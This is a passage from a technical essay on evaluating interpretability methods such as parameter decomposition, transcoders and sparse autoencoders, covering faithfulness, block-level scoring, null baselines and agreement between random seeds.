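If the data contain only single features and the repeated input, the substitute makes no errors and is sparser than the original. A score based on reconstruction and sparsity would therefore rank the wrong computation first. An input with two active features exposes the difference, as does a small change to the repeated input. For example, lowering $x_3$ from 1 to 0.9 changes the substitute's first output from 1 to 0.95, although the original's first output doesn't depend on $x_3$.

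Olah used this sensitivity as a remedy by penalising differences between the two Jacobians, the tables of how strongly each output responds to each input. The penalty removed the memorising unit, though the remaining units were still slightly distorted. He doesn't recommend matching the Jacobians exactly in real models, because he expects superposition to add small, meaningless entries to them.

A related problem affects cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a Boolean toy network with a known multi-step circuit. The transcoder can replace this circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that produce the same behaviour. The two faithfulness requirements of parameter decomposition guard against such substitutions.

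### Scoring equivalent answers equally

A fair score is the same for decompositions that differ only in harmless ways. The paired measure used earlier for the pentagon ignores the order of the pieces and how scale is divided between $u$ and $v$, and it counts extra pieces as errors. If we were comparing two trained networks, we would also have to align their neurons and correct for scaling and rotation, but this isn't necessary for two decompositions of the same weights.

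In practice, one-to-one pairing may differ little from taking each piece's best match. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared both rules on sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activations with a learned dictionary of directions, and found almost identical sets of matched features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds a stricter count in which a feature's input and output vectors must both match the same partner. The count for subcomponents could likewise require $u$ and $v$ to match the same partner.

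Blocks of subcomponents that are always active together need a different comparison. Suppose a linear layer copies three features. Features 1 and 2 are always active together, with independent values, and feature 3 occurs by itself. The answer key lists one matrix per feature:

$$e_1e_1^\top, \qquad e_2e_2^\top, \qquad e_3e_3^\top .$$

A method returns the third matrix correctly but splits the first two features along the diagonals:

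$$\tfrac12(e_1+e_2)(e_1+e_2)^\top, \qquad \tfrac12(e_1-e_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top .$$

Each of these has a cosine similarity of ½ with each of the first two reference matrices. The average over the three pieces is then $(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$ however we pair them, so the method would fail a test that required 0.9. Its answer is still correct, because no evidence favours either way of splitting the block.

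To compare the blocks as wholes, let $q_1, \dots, q_r$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions the returned block reads, and let $s_1, \dots, s_r$ do the same for the reference block. Their overlap is

$$\frac1r \sum_{a=1}^{r}\sum_{b=1}^{r} (q_a \cdot s_b)^2 .$$

In the example, all four products have size $1/\sqrt2$, so the overlap is $\tfrac12 \times 4 \times \tfrac12 = 1$ and the block passes. If the method had grouped features 1 and 3 instead, the overlap would be $\tfrac12$.

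Overlap alone can give a perfect score to a wrong block. A block that rotated features 1 and 2 by a quarter turn would read and write the same plane and score 1, but it would send feature 1 to the wrong output. We should therefore also compare the summed matrices. The sum is exactly right for the diagonal split, while the quarter turn has a cosine similarity of 0 with the reference block. The overlap expected by chance also grows with the size of the block. Two random $r$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an average overlap of $r/d$, which is 0.67 for two planes in three dimensions.

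The scorer must not use the ground truth to decide which pieces form a block, since almost any set of pieces looks better once sorted correctly. The scorer can use the data to group them instead, because the pieces of a block are needed on the same inputs.

The right reference block also depends on the data. Vigouroux and Sharkey applied tPD to the pentagon network with the hidden identity matrix. When they targeted only feature 2, they recovered a single subcomponent of the identity, and this subcomponent copied that feature's direction. When they targeted features 1, 2 and 3, they recovered the whole rank-two block. For a narrow set of inputs, we should compare only what the matrices do to the directions those inputs produce.

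A test also needs networks with nothing to find. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, obtained plausible automatic interpretations from sparse autoencoders even on transformers with random weights. For parameter decomposition, one control would be an invertible $10 \times 10$ matrix with a linear output, whose ten inputs are always active with independent, normally distributed values of equal variance. Almost every input vector needs the whole matrix, so the right answer is one block of rank ten, and a result of ten separate mechanisms would be a false positive. In the compressed computation network, such a control would have shown that the input matrix splits into 100 subcomponents even if its weights are random. The audit checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes comparisons with such null baselines.

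### Agreement between random seeds

Without an answer key, researchers often run a method several times with different random seeds and take agreement as a sign that it found the right parts. Bushnaq and colleagues did this for VPD on their language model. They measured the mean max cosine similarity between two runs, and did the same for transcoders:

| What they compared | Similarity between seeds | Similarity to be expected without training |
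|---|---|---|
| VPD, writing vectors $u$ | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, reading vectors $v$ | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents $uv^\top$ | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD, components after clustering | 0.32 | – |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's final output | 0.35 | – |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.81 | – |
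| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on each layer's output | 0.61 | – |

Agreement between VPD runs is far above the untrained baseline, but a typical subcomponent in one run has no close counterpart in the other. Whole subcomponents agree less than their vectors because the cosine similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their $u$ and $v$ vectors. If the $u$ vectors have similarity 0.5 and so do the $v$ vectors, the matrices have similarity 0.25.

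The similarity between runs rises only from 0.28 for subcomponents to 0.32 for components. If the runs disagreed only because some blocks have no preferred basis, it should rise much more, because clustering subcomponents into components puts each block back together. The small rise suggests that the runs also differ in other ways, but the clustering may have missed many blocks, since Bushnaq and colleagues say they didn't tune it carefully.

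The number of active subcomponents is more stable. Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the usual number available, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. Larger transcoder dictionaries, by contrast, used almost all of their extra units. Extra capacity therefore doesn't lead VPD to split features.

They also checked for splitting geometrically, by counting how many pieces of a small dictionary have more than one match in a large one with a cosine similarity above 0.5. This was true of 57.0% of the units in a per-layer transcoder but only 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. The VPD figure is weaker evidence against splitting than it seems, because VPD's writing vectors have an average best match of only 0.48 between seeds. Many subcomponents may therefore have no match above 0.5, and these don't count as split. The constant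 number of active subcomponents is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

Vigouroux and Sharkey found stronger agreement between seeds when they decomposed the same language model on just the two import prompts, especially for the reading vectors. Of the 77 subcomponents they found with both prompts together, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the runs on a single prompt. But the full VPD decomposition uses 1,708 subcomponents on the same prompts. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that tPD merges subcomponents that are always active together, at constant strength, on its target data. Two runs can therefore agree closely on a description that would change if the data were broader.

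Different seeds can produce different decompositions that are both correct. For example, an identity block has both a diagonal split and an axis split, so Vigouroux and Sharkey call the individual pieces of such a block meaningless. Sparse autoencoders may have the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 of them on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable features lay in a similar subspace across runs. In a synthetic test with known low-rank features, they recovered the right subspace but not the individual features.

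*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that solve physics equations. Sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds learned dictionaries whose matched entries had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but the measured location of causal effects stayed stable between networks.

Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness either. SVD is reproducible when the singular values differ, but it cannot find the pentagon's columns. A biased loss can lead every run to the same wrong answer, as APD's penalty would for the "dog" and "poodle" features. In the table above, the per-layer transcoders trained on each layer's output agree best, but Olah's example shows that a transcoder can learn a computation that the layer doesn't perform.

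Changing the target network's seed is a different test, because it may change the network itself. Olah and colleagues trained two versions of the toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions and compared their products $W^\top W$. After full training, the weights that served the task agreed closely, but the interference weights, which come from squeezing the features together, did not. A correct decomposition must reproduce the interference weights of the network it decomposes, so we shouldn't expect decompositions of the two networks to agree completely.

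### Real mechanisms or useful explanations

The importance of matching the ground truth also depends on what one takes mechanisms to be. Olah asks whether a transcoder captures "the true mechanisms" separately from whether it describes them simply. A needlessly complicated description can still teach us true things about a network, but describing the wrong mechanism undermines the purpose of the research. On this view, a toy network's mechanisms have a correct description even if the available tests can't identify it.

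Bushnaq and colleagues are less certain. They question in a footnote whether mechanisms exist outside toy networks, and they suggest that the low agreement between seeds may not be a defect of VPD. Neural networks may learn well because many different weights solve a task, and there may similarly be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" that are all mechanistically faithful. If so, recovering a unique answer in the pentagon network is weak evidence that a language model has one. They rank mechanistic faithfulness above agreement between seeds.

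A third position is that an explanation only has to work. Bushnaq and colleagues lean this way when they discuss robustness, saying that a decomposition should survive the ablations people intend to perform, on the inputs they care about. By this standard, the exchange of "np" and "pd" counts for more than a high similarity score. But the experiment with two copy mechanisms shows that a decomposition can help predict a network's output without helping anyone remove an ability, so its users have to say in advance what they need it for.

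Non-unique explanations also cause trouble when someone has to rely on one as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices in a circuit analysis and follows their effect on a statement written for a regulator. According to its title, the evidence "does not survive" this variation. *Position* (2026) proposes that papers making causal claims should list the assumptions under which the evidence identifies the answer, and test at least one of them. A paper claiming to have recovered the pentagon network's mechanisms would then state the assumptions that features occur alone often enough and that no two columns are parallel. A researcher could test the first assumption by making two features always occur together and rerunning the method. The method should then split those two columns differently across seeds but return the same block.
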